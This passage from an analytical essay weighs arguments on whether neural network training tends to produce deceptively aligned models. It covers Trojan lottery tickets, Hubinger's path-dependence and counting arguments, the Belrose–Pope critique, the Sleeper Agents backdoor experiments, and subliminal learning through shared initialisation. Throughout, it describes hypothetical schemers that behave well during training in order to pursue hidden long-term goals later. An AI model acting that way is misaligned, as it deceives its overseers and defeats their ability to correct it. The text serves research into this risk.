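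Behaviour planted during training can nevertheless occupy its own subnetwork. Chen (2022), in *Quarantine: Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free*, found that in networks with backdoors, the features behind the backdoor survived pruning much better than ordinary features. Pruning could isolate a "winning Trojan lottery ticket" that kept nearly all of the backdoor but performed at chance on normal inputs.

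This result weakens the last step of Demski's argument. A subnetwork that performs at chance on the real task doesn't lower the loss, so training on T would favour the backdoor only if it shared weights with something useful. A more direct test would apply the Trojan mask to the network's initial weights and check whether the trigger already has any effect.

### Functions instead of agents

The argument is strongest against Wentworth's version, in which the tickets are functions in the tangent space and SGD picks at random among those that fit the data. One participant pointed out that a deceptive ticket that fits perfectly would then be as likely to be picked as any other that does. If deceptive tickets outnumbered honest ones, we should expect deception.

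We can test this with the earlier three-weight model. Fitting T requires the first output to rise by 1 and the second to stay the same. Suppose the unwanted behaviour is a fall of 1 in the output on the new input, and T′ adds this as a third training example.

| How the weights are chosen | Change in output on the new input |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow on T′, starting from zero | −1 |
| Gradient flow on T, starting from zero | +0.33 |
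| Random draws that fit T | +0.33 on average, −1 or lower in about 12% of draws |
| Gradient flow on T, starting from the weights that T′ produced | −1 |

The unwanted function is in the tangent space from the start, and it fits T perfectly. Random selection therefore sometimes picks it or something worse, but gradient flow from zero never does, because it converges to the smallest change that fits T. So Demski's first three steps can hold while the fourth fails. The last row shows the opposite risk, that training on T doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour once it is in place, because there is no error on T's examples to correct.

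These candidates are also functions, not working agents. Demski argues elsewhere in the same post that a system's internal algorithm doesn't matter if the consequences are the same. By that argument, a function that gives the outputs of a schemer is as dangerous as a schemer. In the kernel regime, however, the trained network's output on a new input is its initial output plus a weighted sum of the corrections it learned on the training examples. That output could be harmful by accident, but it's hard to see how such a sum would detect an opportunity to defect in a situation unlike any in training.

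### Demski and Turner on what gradients favour

Demski later debated the same issue with Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who thinks of trained agents as collections of learned drives. They discussed whether training would promote a part of the network that models the training process and aims for low loss. Turner argued that each gradient step goes in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and that most of the movement would be towards computations that don't model training, because these are simpler.

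Demski saw this as a crux because he would consider the problem of deceptive agents basically solved if some measure of simplicity reliably ruled out models of the training process. But he doubted that the obvious measures would rule them out. The shortest program that predicts a great deal of data about our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. Small circuits that perform complex tasks also have to work more like algorithms than lookup tables, so they would model the world in some depth.

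Turner answered that he was claiming only that a network wouldn't deceive people right away, though it might eventually model its training and do so. Training would first build low-level features that are useful on many examples, such as edge detectors, and these would influence everything that came later. He also thought the argument proved too much, because some subnetwork could aim for low loss under any loss function, so no loss function would be safe. Another commenter accepted that conclusion. Demski thought that shaping networks properly would probably require loss functions that depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

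Turner's account of early training fits the evidence on small networks, where simple features come to dominate long before a complete solution exists. This supports his view of the random starting network, but it provides little evidence about a later stage, when a large network already contains a detailed model of the world and a few more training steps could connect that model to a goal.

### Path dependence

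Hubinger focused on this later stage in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumed that training is demanding enough that the model comes to understand exactly what its designers want. An honest model and a deceptive one would then behave identically in training, so the outcome depends on which one training tends to produce. He considered two possibilities.

With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce models that behave differently on new inputs, depending on what each learned along the way. As evidence, Hubinger cited copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data, some of which generalised very differently from others. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. Here he cited grokking, because the networks eventually settle on an exact solution, and the work of Mingard and colleagues on random sampling. He leaned slightly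 towards low path dependence but took both seriously.

The experiments described earlier weaken the evidence from random sampling, since well-initialised SGD clearly beat guess and check on small training sets. ResNet-20's sensitivity to a change in one weight suggests high path dependence, but it is not conclusive, because Hubinger defines path dependence by behaviour on new inputs, and two networks can behave alike even with an error barrier between them.

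His case for deception under high path dependence begins with a model that has learned rough proxies for what its designers want. One example is an agent in the video game CoinRun, which learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Hubinger compared three ways the model could improve:

- Training could perfect the proxies before the model learns that it is in training. He thought this unlikely, because each refinement of a proxy brings less benefit than the last, and learning about the world usually pays better.
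- Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the designers want. He thought this more likely, but the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, and the pointer fails if a human raises it.
- Training could turn the proxies into long-term goals. If the model understands its situation, it will then work out for itself that behaving well in training is the best way to pursue those goals later.

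Hubinger argued that the last change is the shortest and immediately improves performance, because the model starts using everything it understands about the designers' wishes. One reader objected that the assumption that making a goal long-term is easy rests on intuition. This route to deception doesn't need Demski's premise, because training first builds the proxies and knowledge and later builds the deceptive model from them, so the random network can be free of deception.

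### Counting possible schemers

If the path training takes doesn't matter, Hubinger's argument depends on how much of the space of models is deceptive. He argued that there are more ways to be deceptive than honest, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, while an honest model must specify the right goal or at least a correct pointer to it. He also argued from simplicity. Every model needs roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so models differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify their goals. A deceptive model can have a simple long-term goal, which takes few bits to specify however complicated the designers' wishes become.

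Deceptive models do have one disadvantage: they must use extra computation to work out why to behave well. Hubinger doubted that a preference for fast models would help much against them. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger described the result as being some number of bits "underwater". Each bit doubles the odds in favour of deception, so at 10 bits the deceptive outcome is about 1,000 times as likely as the honest one. Selecting among a thousand or so models could roughly offset that, if a test could tell deceptive models from honest ones. At 10,000 bits the ratio is about 10³⁰¹⁰, and the training process would have to change. Hubinger didn't know which figure was closer to the truth.

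This is an example of a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined such arguments in a report on scheming, his term for this kind of deception. A strict version treats all goals that fit the training data as equally likely. A looser version is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until we know more about what training favours.

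Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised both in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their best point is that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Mingard and colleagues' experiments support this, because SGD regularly found functions that a uniform draw would almost never pick.

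One reader replied that researchers had worked hard to find methods that avoid overfitting, and that nobody has yet found methods that avoid scheming. This objection has some merit, but the guess-and-check experiments suggest that ordinary architectures have much of the tendency to generalise before any careful training.

Part of the criticism doesn't apply to Hubinger's version, because it weights functions by how many bits they take to specify instead of counting them all equally. Such a simplicity weighting predicts that networks will generalise. He replied to Belrose and Pope that most ways of making the mathematics more realistic leave his conclusion unchanged, though he agreed that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught". Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he considered experiments the most promising source of evidence.

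The strict count is hard to defend after this exchange. The weighted version could still be right, but it depends on how much probability real training gives to deceptive models compared with honest ones, which nobody has estimated. Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier, which resembles a product of T′, ended with less volume than the normal network. This is only a small hint, because the network was simply a bad classifier and had no goals to conceal.

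### Planted behaviour and shared starting weights

Hubinger also cited the Sleeper Agents experiments against the hope that training would remove deceptive reasoning by itself. In these experiments, he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. This resembles the last row of the table above, where T starts from weights that T′ has already shaped. The experiments show that unwanted behaviour can persist through later training, which matters a great deal if such behaviour ever arises, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce it from a random start.

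Research from 2025 on subliminal learning found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire the teacher's traits even when the outputs seem unrelated to them, but only if the two models share the same initialisation. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* suggests that lottery tickets might explain this requirement, and speculates that an attacker could exploit it.

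The linearised network offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by ∇f(x) · Δ. Training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction

sum over x of (∇f(x) · Δ) ∇f(x)

The inner product of this direction with Δ is the sum of (∇f(x) · Δ)², which can't be negative. So a small step either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them where they are, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes are different and the guarantee no longer holds.

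On this account, the starting weights contain directions that lead to many traits, including the unwanted one. The student moves in the unwanted direction because the teacher already has the trait and its outputs carry traces of Δ. Data from a teacher without the trait would not move the student in that direction.
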